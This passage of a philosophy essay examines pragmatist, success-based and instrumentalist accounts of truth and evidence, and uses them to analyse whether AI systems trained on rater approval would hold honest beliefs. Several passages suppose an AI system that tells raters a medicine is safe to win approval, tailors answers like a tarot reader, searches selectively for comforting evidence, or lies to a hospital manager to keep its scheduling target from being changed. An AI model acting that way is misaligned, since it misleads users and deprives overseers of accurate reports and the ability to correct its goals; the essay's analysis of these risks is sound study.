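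Simon Blackburn drops the guarantee of success. He claims only that when actions based on a thought about some object typically succeed, they do so at least partly because of something about that object. This handles the locked gate well, since it doesn't imply that Maya would catch the train. González de Prado Salas doubts that it fully avoids the difficulty, because what counts as explaining a success depends on what one wants to know. Nanay instead moves back towards Ramsey and applies the theory only to the simple mental states that directly guide bodily movements.

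I think these objections seriously weaken success semantics as a complete theory of what beliefs are about, but they give us much less reason to think that truth is close to approval. A locked gate and low air pressure are facts about the world, and adding them to the conditions for success doesn't make whether the train leaves at five depend on anyone's opinion.

### Beliefs that guide no action

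Opinion is more likely to enter through beliefs that nobody acts on. Someone may believe that Caesar had a headache on the morning of his murder and never act on it. Ramsey said that any belief may lead to action only in particular circumstances, so one has to consider what the believer would do if those circumstances arose. Blackburn prefers to start with the parts of a thought. "Caesar" and "headache" each occur in many other thoughts, some of which guide action, and those thoughts could determine what the unused one is about.

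A bet is the obvious way for an otherwise idle belief to guide action. But nobody can now find out how Caesar felt, so the success of a bet about his headache would depend on the referee's verdict rather than on the headache. Blackburn's approach does better here, because doctors and their patients deal with actual headaches.

### Why prefer true beliefs?

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich questioned whether people have good reason to care about truth. He imagined a man called Harry who had a true belief about when his flight left, caught the flight and died when it crashed. If Harry had wrongly believed that it left an hour later, he would have missed it and lived.

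Stich's more general argument is that the ordinary way of matching mental states with conditions in the world is one of countless possible ways, each of which would give its own counterpart of truth. Call a belief true* if the condition that one of these alternatives assigns to it holds. Stich asked why anyone should want their beliefs to be true rather than true*, and having grown up with the ordinary scheme is not much of a reason. In *Undoing the Truth Fetish*, Shamik Dasgupta more recently put a similar question to philosophers who take truth to be a kind of correspondence. If there are many correspondences between beliefs and the world, they need to explain why this one should guide what people believe.

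Success semantics has an answer. It looks for the conditions that explain why people's actions succeed when they do, so its choice of match isn't arbitrary. Ramsey gave a similar reason for wanting to believe $p$ when $p$ is the case. He said the effects are "more often satisfactory", which allows for exceptions like Harry.

One could still define a rival to truth that agrees with it except where a falsehood would serve the believer better. By definition, this rival would never serve anyone worse than truth does, but nobody could aim at it. To pick out the useful falsehood, Harry would have needed to know that the plane would crash, and then he could have stayed at home. This objection fails when the benefit comes from the believing itself. The runner who runs faster when she expects to win doesn't run faster because she knows the odds. So the usefulness of truth in guiding action is a good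 general reason to prefer true beliefs, but it has exceptions.

### What a system trained on approval would believe

On Ramsey's view, step 1 of the argument about honest AI holds only if "success" means success that depends on what the belief is about. In the earlier example, the raters like to hear that a medicine is safe, and some internal state leads the system to call it safe and earn a high reward. If that state is a belief, Ramsey would work out what it is about by asking when the resulting behaviour succeeds. It succeeds when the raters approve, whether or not the medicine is safe. So the belief is that the raters will like being told that the medicine is safe.

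This belief may well be true, but the system doesn't express it by saying that the medicine is safe. Honesty would require it to say "you will like hearing that this medicine is safe", which would probably get less approval. So step 4, the claim that training for honesty rewards whatever gets approval, doesn't follow.

If the raters were always right about medicines, the system would be rewarded for calling a medicine safe exactly when it was safe and exactly when the raters would approve. The reward therefore could not show whether the system's belief was about safety or approval. In the same way, catching the train did not settle the departure time. Telling safety and approval apart would require tasks in which the medicine's safety affects the result regardless of what the raters think, such as choosing a treatment for a simulated patient.

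## Jordan Peterson, Sam Harris and survival as the test of truth

If success decides what is true, survival looks like a much stricter criterion of success than approval, because nobody can survive a fatal disease through flattery. The Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson defended a version of this criterion in January 2017 on the podcast of Sam Harris, an American neuroscientist best known for his criticism of religion. Harris had hoped to discuss religion and ethics, but they spent most of the episode, *What is True?* (Harris, 2017), disagreeing about the meaning of "true".

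Two days later, Harris (2017) published an essay about the exchange. He understood Peterson to be claiming that any belief system compatible with human survival must be true, and any that gets people killed must be false. Harris, who holds the correspondence view, wrote that he couldn't quite convince himself that Peterson meant it.

### How Peterson got from values to survival

*A Short Review of the Peterson-Harris Interview*, published by Shenvi Apologetics and written by a Christian critic of Peterson's view, explains Peterson's reasoning. Harris offered "smallpox is a virus" as a plain fact. Peterson replied that people know this only because scientists thought the disease worth studying and the experiments worth doing, so nobody can affirm the fact without also affirming those values. He then argued that values get their worth from helping humanity survive. In his view, if the scientists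 turned smallpox into a weapon and killed half the world, "smallpox is a virus" would still be correct in a narrow scientific sense but ultimately not true.

Peterson gave a better argument for tying truth to action when he debated Harris in Dublin in 2018. In Petersonsphere's *AC Harris/Murray/Peterson Discussion*, a transcript of that debate, he points out that an animal is surrounded by far more facts than it can use, yet can do only one thing at a time. Its nervous system, which evolved over billions of years, has to discard nearly all of those facts. The result resembles a low-resolution photograph, which omits detail without being inaccurate. Peterson said that an axe is good enough if it is sharp enough to chop down the tree, and that people without infinite knowledge define truth partly in this way.

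He also accused Harris of wrongly treating science as more basic than survival. According to Harris, Peterson thinks that Harris sees "ethics as nested inside scientific realism", the view that science describes a world that exists independently of us. Peterson himself sees "scientific realism as nested inside Darwinian competition". Harris holds that what people should do depends on facts that science can discover. Peterson regards science as one of the things that a species does, so a species that destroys itself by doing science has failed at something more basic. His standard included more than the number of survivors. In an email that Harris published, he described acting well as acting so that family, society and ecosystem thrive, now and in the future.

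But the axe example supports a different criterion from the one Peterson defended on the podcast. An axe is good enough for a particular job. The belief that smallpox is a virus is good enough for making a vaccine and for making a weapon, so it passes the test of usefulness for a particular job in both cases, but it passes the test of survival only if nobody uses the weapon.

Harris accepted much of Peterson's starting point. He wrote that science presupposes values such as logical consistency and respect for evidence, and that anyone who wants to know the cause of an illness ought to look for what regularly accompanies it. But he denied that this makes scientific truth depend on survival. A surveyor who doesn't care about accuracy will probably measure a field wrong, but his carelessness doesn't change the field's length.

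### Smallpox, bombs and insects

Harris asked Peterson to imagine a laboratory that studies smallpox. If everyone's gloves are intact, the scientists develop a vaccine, and by Peterson's survival test it is true that smallpox is a virus. If one glove has a microscopic hole, the disease escapes and kills people, and the same statement is false, even though the virus is identical in both cases. According to Shenvi Apologetics, Peterson called such thought experiments unrealistic but didn't explain why.

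Peterson did accept another of Harris's objections, that on Peterson's view nobody can know today whether smallpox is a virus, because the disaster might come in a hundred years. Survival therefore can't be used as a reward for training an AI system, because the result would come far too late. The approval of this week's raters would be weak evidence of truth at best, as it is on James's long-run view, so Peterson's view doesn't lead to step 4 of the argument about honest AI.

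Quillette's *Sam Harris and Jordan Peterson* applies the criterion to physics. If a nuclear war destroyed civilisation, Peterson would apparently have to say that modern physics, or something about it, had been false. But some people might survive and have children, so it is unclear whether physics would have failed the test. Any cutoff based on the number of deaths would be arbitrary. Harris raised the same problem on the podcast, and Peterson called it a reasonable objection.

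A worse problem is that nuclear bombs explode only because the physics is right. If physicists had been wrong about splitting the atom, the bombs would have been duds and everyone would have lived. So by the survival criterion, the accurate theory would count as false and the mistaken one might well count as true. Ramsey's account implies the opposite, because the generals wanted to destroy cities and succeeded by relying on the physics.

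Peterson could be read more charitably as criticising a civilisation that learned how to build such weapons before it learned restraint. That is a serious criticism, but it depends on the physics being true, since a false theory of the atom would have been much less dangerous. The distinction also matters for honesty. On the correspondence view, an AI system asked to help spread smallpox can refuse, but it cannot honestly say that a method is false if it believes the method would work. It could honestly say so if catastrophic beliefs were false by definition.

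Harris's own example was a swarm of disease-bearing insects that wipes out humanity. He asked whether the insects would then have a better worldview than ours, and said the answer was obvious, because no insect could even ask the question. Peterson could fairly reply that insects don't hold theories, so they have none to call true.

The example works better with people. Suppose doctors on one island correctly identify the mosquito that carries a new fever, but too late to save anyone. People on a second island believe that the moon causes fevers, and they survive because their island is too windy for mosquitoes. A defender of Peterson could reply that a belief passes the survival test only if people survive because of it, and the second islanders survived because of the wind. That reply answers the island example but not the bomb example, in which the accurate theory did contribute to the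 deaths.

Peterson apparently had doubts of his own, as Shenvi Apologetics reports that he wondered aloud whether truth will ultimately produce human survival. On his definition, the answer is yes automatically, which is a version of Russell's objection to James. *The Appeal of Absurd Theories of Truth*, a post on the philosophy blog Fake Nous, adds that if truth were usefulness, a witness could swear to say whatever is useful. Perhaps Peterson was asking whether beliefs that are correct in the narrow scientific sense help people to survive. That is a good question, but then correctness in the narrow sense is what everyone else calls truth.

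The same post disputes Peterson's argument that "true" originally described an arrow that flies straight to its target, which would suit a view of truth as reaching one's goal. According to the post, this use dates from around 1800, the oldest meaning was closer to "faithful" or "honest", and a word's origin doesn't settle what it means now.

### Metaphorical truth

Bret Weinstein, the evolutionary biologist who moderated two debates between Peterson and Harris in Vancouver in 2018, calls a belief metaphorically true if it is literally false but benefits people who act as if it were true. According to Summify's *Sam Harris & Jordan Peterson in Vancouver 2018 (with Bret Weinstein moderating)*, a machine-made summary of the second night, one example was the safety rule that every gun is loaded. Many guns are not loaded, but people who treat them all as loaded are less likely to shoot a friend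 by accident.

A true statement about risk explains why the rule works. People can't always tell whether a gun is loaded, and sometimes they wrongly remember having emptied it. Let $p$ be the probability that a supposedly empty gun is loaded and goes off, $L$ the harm if it does so while pointing at somebody, and $c$ the trouble of pointing it elsewhere. Caution is worthwhile whenever

$$pL > c$$

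Even if $p$ is one in ten thousand, moving one's hand is worthwhile, because a life is worth far more than ten thousand times the trouble. Someone who understands this has good reason to be as careful as someone who thinks the gun is loaded.

Believing that every gun is loaded leads to different behaviour from believing that any gun might be loaded. A farmer who sincerely believed the first would never load his own gun, so it could be empty when he needed it against a bear. People who follow the safety rule load their guns when they need to, which suggests that they don't literally believe every gun is loaded. They believe that any gun might be, and use the false sentence as a reminder.

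Petersonsphere's *Metaphorical Truth Vs. Literal Truth*, a transcript of a video commentary, discusses another of Weinstein's examples. Porcupines can't throw their quills, but quill wounds can be dangerous, and people who hear that porcupines can throw them three feet will keep at least that far away. The commentator argues that the false story is more useful than the literal truth, because the exact safe distance depends on the position and speed of every quill and every part of one's body.

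But a true rule can be simple too. "Stay three feet away, because porcupines can move suddenly and their quills cause infections" is about as easy to remember. It is also safer, since a child who thinks porcupines are dangerous because they throw their quills might pick up a dead one.

In Dublin, Harris made a similar point about tarot cards. A reading can usefully prompt someone to think about opportunities they are missing, even if they know the cards fell at random. Peterson added that a skilled reader watches how the client responds and continues with whatever gets a positive reaction. He compared this to the way child witnesses work out from an interviewer's expression what the interviewer wants to hear. An AI system trained on approval could learn to do much the same, but a listener's approval doesn't make a child's testimony or an AI system's answer true.

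A false belief might still motivate people better than a true one. Perhaps people who think a gun only might be loaded become careless over time, so the false rule that every gun is loaded saves more lives. But to recommend the false rule for that reason, someone has to know how many accidents happen under each rule, and that knowledge has to be accurate in the ordinary sense.

Harris gave a general version of this reply in Dublin while discussing the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, who argues that evolution favours useful misperceptions. Harris said that if people can distinguish a useful misunderstanding from a correct understanding, they already have an idea of truth that is separate from usefulness. A commenter on *The Jordan Peterson Mask*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that people need a lot of accurate beliefs to judge which ones are worth sacrificing for some benefit,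 and that each sacrifice makes them worse at judging the next.

### Asking whether a goal is right

These difficulties become more serious when the belief is about the goal itself. Suppose that being true means serving some goal $G$:

$$p \text{ is true} \iff \text{believing } p \text{ serves } G$$

Let $m$ be the statement that $G$ is the wrong goal. Then

$$m \text{ is true} \iff \text{believing } m \text{ serves } G$$

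The right-hand side contains nothing about whether $G$ is a bad goal. People who believe $m$ will usually pursue $G$ less, so $m$ will usually count as false, however bad $G$ is. But a man who wants above all to be happy may become happier once he decides that happiness is the wrong goal. His new belief would then count as true only because it made him happier, which is hardly evidence that happiness is the wrong goal.

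The same thing happens if someone gives an AI system a goal and then asks whether the goal is right. Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling system to make the average wait as short as possible. One morning, a single doctor has two ten-minute appointments and an urgent operation that takes an hour. If the operation goes first, the three patients wait 0, 60 and 70 minutes, an average of about 43. If it goes last, they wait 0, 10 and 20 minutes, an average of 10, so the system makes the sickest patient wait longest. When the manager asks whether a short average wait is the right goal, "no" seems correct. But if a belief is true only when it serves that goal, "no" is false, because anyone who believed it would do the operation first and increase the average wait.

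Peterson is in a better position than this because his criterion is human survival, not whatever target the hospital chose. He can say that the target is mistaken if it makes families and societies less likely to thrive. But if he means survival alone, his criterion doesn't settle the hospital case, since the human species will survive either schedule. He also can't treat survival itself as open to correction in the same way, because evidence that something matters more than survival would count as true only if believing it helped people to survive.

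Harris thinks people have already corrected the standard by which evolution selected them. If they shared that standard, he writes, every man's deepest desire would be to donate to sperm banks and father thousands of children. Most men don't want this, and people care for disabled children even though doing so would probably have put their ancestors at a disadvantage in times of scarcity.

Harris thinks science can inform values by discovering what makes the lives of conscious creatures better or worse. He can therefore say that the sickest patient's suffering under the hospital's schedule is a fact, and that the system could discover it whatever its target. But he can't claim that such facts alone show that suffering is what matters. In Dublin, he called values "simply facts about the experience of conscious creatures", and thought this would hold for everyone if they agreed to use the word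 that way. That is a proposal about language, which no measurement could confirm. Peterson objects at this point. In his description of the debates, he agrees that ethics needs a better basis than arbitrary revelation or opinion, but doesn't agree that the world of facts can provide one.

Peterson and Harris both build their highest value into a definition, but Harris defines "values" and doesn't redefine "true". Someone who thinks well-being is the wrong goal can still say so, and might be right, even if nobody knows how to settle the question.

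Harris's concession that science presupposes values also applies to the AI system. Its answer about the goal is worth little unless the system respects evidence for reasons other than the goal. If it learned in training to accept evidence only when doing so shortens the average wait, it would have no reason to accept evidence that short waits are harming patients.

Neither view of truth guarantees that the system will report what it finds. If the system pursues only a short average wait, and the manager would change that target if he knew about the sickest patients, then the system, like the car dealer, has a reason to lie. It could keep its target by telling him that the target is fine.

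## Thomas Kelly and the difference between evidence and advantage as reasons to believe

Most people would say that the hospital's scheduling system ought to accept evidence that short waits are harming patients, even though accepting it doesn't shorten the average wait. Epistemic instrumentalism is one account of why it ought to. On this view, epistemic rationality is a kind of practical rationality, and people should follow their evidence because doing so is a good means to something they want. In the usual version, they want to believe truths and avoid falsehoods.

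An epistemic instrumentalist can accept the correspondence view of truth and say that evidence matters because it helps people reach the truth. Epistemic instrumentalism is therefore not an instrumentalist conception of truth, and step 1 of the argument about honest AI doesn't follow. A related worry is that if people should follow evidence only because it serves their goals, someone with unusual goals may have no reason to follow it.

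### The technology of truth-seeking

*Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (Brössel, Eder and Huber, 2014) quotes the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who called normative epistemology, the study of how people ought to form beliefs, "the technology of truth-seeking" and classed it as a branch of engineering. An engineer who says that a bridge ought to have thicker cables means that it will probably fall down without them. Once she has named the purpose, her "ought" is an ordinary claim about what will achieve it. Similarly, "you ought to check a second source" would mean that checking one helps you reach the truth.

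Much of the view's appeal is that it assumes less than its opponents do. According to Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, those opponents have to treat the claim that one ought to believe in line with the evidence as a basic fact with no further explanation. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, adds that hardly anyone denies that following evidence is useful, and that this usefulness already explains why people developed standards for belief and respect those who meet them. If the standards also had some authority unconnected with usefulness, it would be suspiciously lucky that people had come to value the right thing for a different reason.

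This question also matters to moral philosophers. Some of them defend duties that bind people whatever they want by pointing out that evidence seems to bind people in the same way. If the authority of evidence depends on people's goals, these philosophers can no longer rely on that comparison.

### The film whose ending you would rather not know

The philosopher Thomas Kelly attacked the view in "Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality: A Critique" (2003). His best-known example is a film that he hasn't seen and whose ending he makes a deliberate effort not to find out. With a film-goer in his place, the argument runs:

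1. If epistemic instrumentalism is correct, a person has reason to believe something only if believing it would serve some goal of hers.
2. The film-goer has no goal that knowing the ending would serve, and she has one that it would frustrate.
3. A friend who has seen the film blurts out that the detective did it.
4. She now has reason to believe that the detective did it.
5. So she has a reason for belief that no goal of hers supplies, and epistemic instrumentalism is false.

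To test step 4, the important one, imagine that a critic with a review due in an hour overhears the same remark and is delighted. His goals are the opposite of hers, but he has exactly the same grounds for thinking that the detective did it. If reasons for belief depended on goals in the way that reasons for action do, only he would have a reason to believe it.

An instrumentalist could say that the film-goer does want the truth, but wants the surprise more. Brössel and colleagues go further and suggest that she is trying to learn the ending in a particularly entertaining way. That fits someone who is about to see the film, but it doesn't help with Kelly's other examples. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a philosophy seminar, lists these alongside the film. Kelly had no wish to know whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed, or whether the American politician Hubert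 Humphrey was an only child, so there was no interest for a competing goal to outweigh. Anything he came across that supported an answer would still be evidence for it.

Another reply is that belief aims at truth, so anyone who forms a belief about Humphrey's family takes on that aim. According to the handout, Kelly thought this was a bad inference. His heart's function is to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that he aims to pump blood. The reply also doesn't cover people who have evidence about Humphrey but haven't yet formed a belief.

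The philosopher Stephen Grimm turned the point about trivial facts into a dilemma. Suppose someone idly counts the specks of dust on a desk, loses concentration and concludes that there are eighteen. We can criticise her belief as little better than a guess. If only important truths are worth having, it is hard to see what would justify this criticism, since the number of specks doesn't matter. But if every truth is worth having, so is the truth about every speck on every desk, which Grimm found deeply implausible.

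### Bribes, leaps and too many reasons

If goals give us reasons for belief, they can give us reasons to believe even things we seem to have no reason to believe. *practical vs epistemic reasons* (2021), a text on the website of the philosopher Dan Baras, describes a billionaire who offers $1,000 to anyone who believes a given statement. Suppose the statement is that the Thames flows through Paris. The offer makes the belief worth having, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true.

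William James's example of a climber is harder, because there the belief affects the facts. The climber is stuck and can escape only by a dangerous leap, which he is more likely to make if he believes he will make it. Write $s_1$ for his chance of success if he believes this and $s_0$ for his chance if he doubts it. The belief is to his advantage whenever

$$s_1 > s_0$$

Suppose confidence raises the climber's chance of landing safely from 50 to 90 per cent. Once he is confident and knows what confidence does for him, his evidence supports the belief that he will land safely. Now suppose confidence raises his chance from 10 to 30 per cent. This is a larger proportional gain, but he will probably fall even if he is confident. He benefits from the belief in both cases, but his evidence supports it only in the first. The runner who has lost every race and runs faster when she expects to win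 is probably in the second position.

Restricting the goal to truth excludes the billionaire's money but doesn't solve the whole problem. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* points out that a belief held against decisive evidence could lead to more true beliefs later. For example, a religious order might open its archive only to historians who sincerely believe a legend about its founder. A historian who managed to believe the legend would gain one false belief and hundreds of true ones, but nobody would say that the archive's contents are evidence for the legend.

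Many philosophers therefore describe advantages as reasons to bring a belief about, and deny that they are reasons for thinking it true. Kelly argued for something close to this in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes* (2002), a year before his critique of instrumentalism. The paper starts with an example from Richard Feldman. Someone offers you a large sum if you believe that the lights are on in your office, so you turn them on. You get the money, and your belief is perfectly rational. But you hold it because you can see that the room is lit, and the money was your reason for pressing the switch.

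The relevant relation is between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it. A consideration can be essential to causing a belief without being that reason. In another of Kelly's examples, you hear a false report that Smith has won the lottery, drive to his house to ask for money and find that he lives in a mansion. You wouldn't have learned that he was rich if you hadn't believed the report. But when he tells you that the report was false, you still believe that he is rich, because your reason for believing it is now the mansion.

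We can test what a belief rests on by asking what would make the person give it up. Kelly applies this test to an agnostic who decides, in the spirit of Pascal's wager, that believing in God is a good bet. She attends services and seeks out believers until she sincerely believes. Then a despot seizes power and begins to persecute the faithful. She notices that her belief has become a liability but doesn't lose it, so it didn't rest on the expected benefit. If the despot had come to power while she was still trying to believe, she would have stopped trying, because her efforts did rest on that benefit.

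Kelly concludes that advantage cannot make a belief rational in the way it can make an action rational. He claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. He has no full account of what it is for a belief to rest on a reason, and his explanation of why beliefs can't rest on advantages, that this inability is part of what makes a state a belief, is only a hypothesis.

Kelly does allow that advantage can justify supposing something. People preparing for a flood may sensibly suppose that it will come, even if it probably won't. The safety rule that every gun is loaded looks like a supposition of this kind.

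Not everyone accepts the division. Selim Berker thinks the billionaire's offer is a reason to intend to believe, and *practical vs epistemic reasons* objects that the billionaire is paying for the belief, not the intention. That seems right, but it settles only which states an advantage can be a reason for, since neither side thinks that $1,000 makes it likelier that the Thames flows through Paris. Bradley (2024), in *How to Combine Epistemic and Practical Reason*, proposes a way to merge both kinds of reason into a verdict about what to believe all things considered, but this still requires working out separately what the evidence supports and what would be useful.

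### Which goals, and whose?

Instrumentalists have answered Kelly mainly by changing the goals that rational belief is meant to serve. The philosopher M. Lockard separates two forms of instrumentalism that Kelly's critique treats together. In the intellectualist form, a belief is rational if it follows rules that promote epistemic ends, such as believing truths. In the pragmatist form, the rules may promote any ends the believer has.

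The distinction is useful because the two forms face different problems. An intellectualist can dismiss the bribe, since money is not an epistemic end, but has trouble with the film-goer, who lacks the epistemic end in question. A pragmatist can always find some goal, but then has to explain why $1,000 doesn't count. Lockard argues against both forms.

Hilary Kornblith made the most ambitious attempt to find a goal that applies in every case. He argued that true beliefs help people get whatever they want, so anyone who wants anything has reason to care about truth. Hannon and Woodard reply with the example of a man who decides, without evidence, that Central Park contains 1,765,920 blades of grass. On Kornblith's account, we could criticise him only by showing that the number matters to something he cares about. That is implausible, and it is not why his belief is bad.

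Some of Kornblith's defenders say that following evidence is useful as a general rule, even when it isn't useful in a particular case. Hannon and Woodard compare this to following a usually reliable map despite having good reason to think it is leading you the wrong way. If the rule has authority only because it is useful, it is hard to see why it keeps that authority in cases where it is plainly useless.

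Willoughby relies on the large number of goals that following evidence serves, and gives up the claim that it is always useful. Following evidence helps people find food, plan for old age and earn the trust of others. Even a fact that has no use now may be useful later, for example on a quiz show. He compares following evidence to health, which hardly anyone pursues all the time but which helps with nearly every other goal. That is why "it's healthy" is usually a good enough reason for eating vegetables, and why people rarely add "if you want to be healthy".

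Willoughby applies this to a version of the film case in which Max misses the last episode of his favourite series, and a colleague tells him that a character dies. Willoughby says that believing this would serve plenty of Max's goals. If Max refused to believe his colleague, she would feel distrusted and might lose respect for him.

This reply is weaker than it looks. The colleague's feelings give Max a reason to seem to believe her, and he could do that by nodding. Willoughby concedes that a brilliant liar could get the social benefits without the belief, but says that most people can't keep up that much deception. Even if that's true, the social benefit of believing her doesn't depend on how strong the evidence is. If the colleague were a known prankster who had invented endings before, she would be just as hurt if Max doubted her, but he would have much weaker evidence that the character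 dies.

Willoughby also considers an idealised Max whose only goal is to believe that the character survives. He says this Max has no epistemic reason either way, and that philosophers who feel otherwise are overextending a rule of thumb that works for nearly every real person. Max's belief still goes against the evidence, but on this account that gives him no reason to change it. This is a reasonable explanation of intuitions about strange minds, but it doesn't remove the difficulty Kelly raises about ordinary people and trivia, where it seems natural to say that someone has evidence, and so a reason to believe, without first asking what else they want.

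Michelle Dyke proposes that the relevant goals belong to groups. On her account, the film-goer has reason to believe the spoiler because she belongs to communities that aim at knowledge, whatever she wants for herself. This handles the case of the unwanted ending well, and it explains why private advantages and epistemic reasons feel so different, since they come from different sets of goals.

But groups can have bad epistemic goals too. The religious order in the earlier example may want its members to believe the legend. If the order's goals determine what its members have reason to believe, a novice who finds documents disproving the legend has less reason to accept them than an outsider does. Dyke could answer that the novice also belongs to larger communities with better aims, but then she needs a way to choose among communities that doesn't already favour the ones that respect evidence.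 The seminar handout raises a different problem for Grimm's social account, on which people should preserve anything that might be useful to someone else. By that principle, it would be wrong to crumple a sheet of paper, because a stranger might want it flat.

Hannon and Woodard also appeal to society, but they start from shared rules. They accept that following the evidence sometimes benefits nobody in particular, but argue that common norms of inquiry serve people's collective goals by coordinating how everyone forms beliefs, which makes it safer to rely on what others say. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light on an empty road benefits nobody, but the rule still applies to him because it helps traffic in general.

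This is the most promising of the social replies, since it explains why nobody can escape the norm by announcing that they don't care about truth. But it still has to answer the objection about the misleading map. Other people clearly have reason to want the driver to stop, and to blame him if he doesn't. That doesn't settle whether he himself has a reason to stop when he can see that the road is empty, which is the question Kelly's examples raised. Belief also differs from testimony, since the community needs the film-goer not to mislead others about the ending, and she could manage that by keeping quiet.

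### Truth as a goal one need not have

Brössel and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a reason can exist even if the person lacks the goal it serves. They compare evidence with financial reasons. There is a financial reason to buy a lottery ticket if buying it maximises one's expected gain, whether or not one cares about money. Likewise, there is an epistemic reason to believe something if believing it is a good means of believing the truth about it. Such a reason becomes what they call a *de facto* reason, one that bears on what the person ought actually to believe, only if she has the goal of believing the truth about the matter.

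They illustrate this with a man who has strong evidence that his wife is unfaithful, but whose life will go better if he believes she is faithful. If he manages to believe it, he is epistemically irrational but *de facto* rational. He is like a rich man who gives money away because he wants to do good. The gift is financially irrational, but nobody concludes from this that financial rationality has nothing to do with means and ends.

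Kelly had considered a reply of this sort and rejected it, arguing that only goals a person actually holds affect what it is instrumentally rational for her to do. The handout calls that claim controversial. Many philosophers now think that a person's reason to raise her hand comes from having a good reason to ask a question, not merely from having the goal of asking one. The reply by Brössel and colleagues is also the best answer to the film case, because it lets the film-goer and the critic have the same epistemic reason.

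To show that rational belief really is a means to truth, they use results about degrees of belief. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 60 per cent confident that it won't. One common way to measure her inaccuracy is to square the distance between each degree of belief and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If it rains, she scores

$$(1-0.6)^2 + (0-0.6)^2 = 0.52$$

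and she scores the same if it stays dry. Had she been 50 per cent confident of each, she would have scored 0.50 either way. So she could have been closer to the truth whatever the weather did. A theorem by James Joyce says, roughly, that people avoid this kind of guaranteed loss exactly when their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

That connects a norm to the goal of accuracy, but it covers less than Kelly's notion of following the evidence. A man under a cloudless sky who is 99 per cent confident of rain and 1 per cent confident of dry weather obeys the laws of probability, so the theorem does not rule out his beliefs, although he seems to have badly misjudged his evidence.

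Defenders of the account also accept an unwelcome consequence, which is that the husband makes no mistake by his own standards, and neither does anyone else who ignores evidence they have no wish to follow. Grimm objected to a similar proposal that calling a belief unjustified criticizes the person for believing it, and does not merely assess their technique, as if one were grading a shot at a target. Anyone who shares that reaction will think that Brössel and colleagues have explained how to assess beliefs without explaining why the assessment has authority. Stephen Stich's doubt about why anyone should value truth arises at this point.

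### Reward as a cause of belief

Training resembles the billionaire's offer in that a reward can cause a belief without supplying evidence for it. Suppose raters reward a system for calling a medicine safe, and after training it believes the medicine is safe, though no new evidence about the medicine has come to light. But the system doesn't accept an offer, so training is closer to hypnosis than to bribery.

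Reward can also produce beliefs with better grounds than this. If the raters are pharmacologists, their approval is some evidence about medicines, much as expert testimony is. And a system rewarded for accurate predictions might learn to read clinical trials properly. Its later beliefs would then be based on the trials, even though it learned to read them because of reward. In the same way, your belief about Smith is based on seeing the mansion, even though you went there because of a false report.

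Kelly's test can distinguish these cases in principle. A researcher could tell the system that the trial data were fabricated, separately change what the raters like, and see which change makes it stop calling the medicine safe. If only the second change does, the system's answer wasn't based on the trials and, on Ramsey's account, may not have expressed a belief about the medicine.

The test would miss a subtler effect. Kelly points out that someone could follow the evidence perfectly and still end up with convenient beliefs, by investigating further only when the evidence so far is unwelcome. A system rewarded for reassuring people might similarly learn to keep searching after a worrying result and stop after a comforting one, even though each of its beliefs could fit the evidence it had.

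For a non-instrumentalist such as Kelly, a system that believes whatever it is rewarded for believing is defective because its beliefs don't rest on evidence. It would be defective whatever its goals were, and even if all the rewarded beliefs happened to be true.

An instrumentalist's idea of a defect depends on which goals count. Brössel and colleagues could say that the system is epistemically irrational, because chasing reward is a poor means to truth. But if reward is its only goal, they would also have to call it *de facto* rational, like the husband. A pragmatist in Lockard's sense would find fault only where the system's false beliefs reduce its reward. On Willoughby's account, much depends on how many goals the system has. A system with a single goal would be the closest real counterpart to his idealised Max, although training on a single number doesn't guarantee a single goal. Hannon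 and Woodard could object on behalf of everyone who relies on what the system says.

An instrumentalist can also blame the developers, if they wanted true answers and chose a reward that was a bad means of getting them. This criticism doesn't require the system to have a goal, but it does require a distinction between true answers and rewarded ones. Epistemic instrumentalists can draw that distinction as easily as Kelly can, since they can agree that whether the husband's wife is unfaithful doesn't depend on what it benefits him to believe.

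## Whether success requires accurate beliefs

Epistemic instrumentalists think people should follow their evidence because doing so helps them get what they want. Research in biology and mathematics bears on whether it does, and the results seem to conflict. Some researchers argue that evolution favours creatures that perceive what is useful over those that perceive what is there. Others have proved that a rational agent never expects free information to make it do worse, and that an agent which succeeds at enough different tasks must have learned how its environment works.

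Most scientists who study perception assume that perceiving the world accurately helps animals survive and reproduce. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, a paper from Donald Hoffman's group, describes and then disputes the usual argument, that those of our ancestors who saw the world more accurately outcompeted the rest and passed on their better senses. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue folder on the screen lets you open a file, although nothing inside the machine is blue or shaped like a folder, and seeing the actual circuits would make that harder.

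### Foragers that see only what pays

A small example shows how an inaccurate view of the world could outcompete an accurate one. Patches of ground contain 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of water, each equally often. A forager comes across two patches at random and chooses one. Too little water leaves it thirsty and too much may drown it, so the four quantities give it benefits of 1, 5, 5 and 1 respectively. It can see each patch only as red or green.

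Suppose patches with 1 or 2 units look red and patches with 3 or 4 look green. The colours then track how much water there is, but they are useless for choosing, because each colour pays 3 on average. This forager earns 3. Now suppose that 1 and 4 look red while 2 and 3 look green. Every green patch pays 5 and every red one pays 1, so the forager earns 5 unless both patches are red, which happens a quarter of the time:

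$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 5 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 1 = 4$$

It does better, although it cannot tell a puddle from a flood.

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (2010), Mark, Marion and Hoffman simulated larger competitions of this kind. In the main one, two agents took turns choosing among three territories, each holding between 1 and 100 units of a resource. The payoff was highest at around 50 units. "Truth" agents saw the exact quantity. "Critical realist" agents saw three colours, each covering an unbroken range of quantities. "Interface" agents also saw three colours, but one colour could cover both too little and too much, as red does in the small example. Strategies that earned more than average became more common in the next generation.

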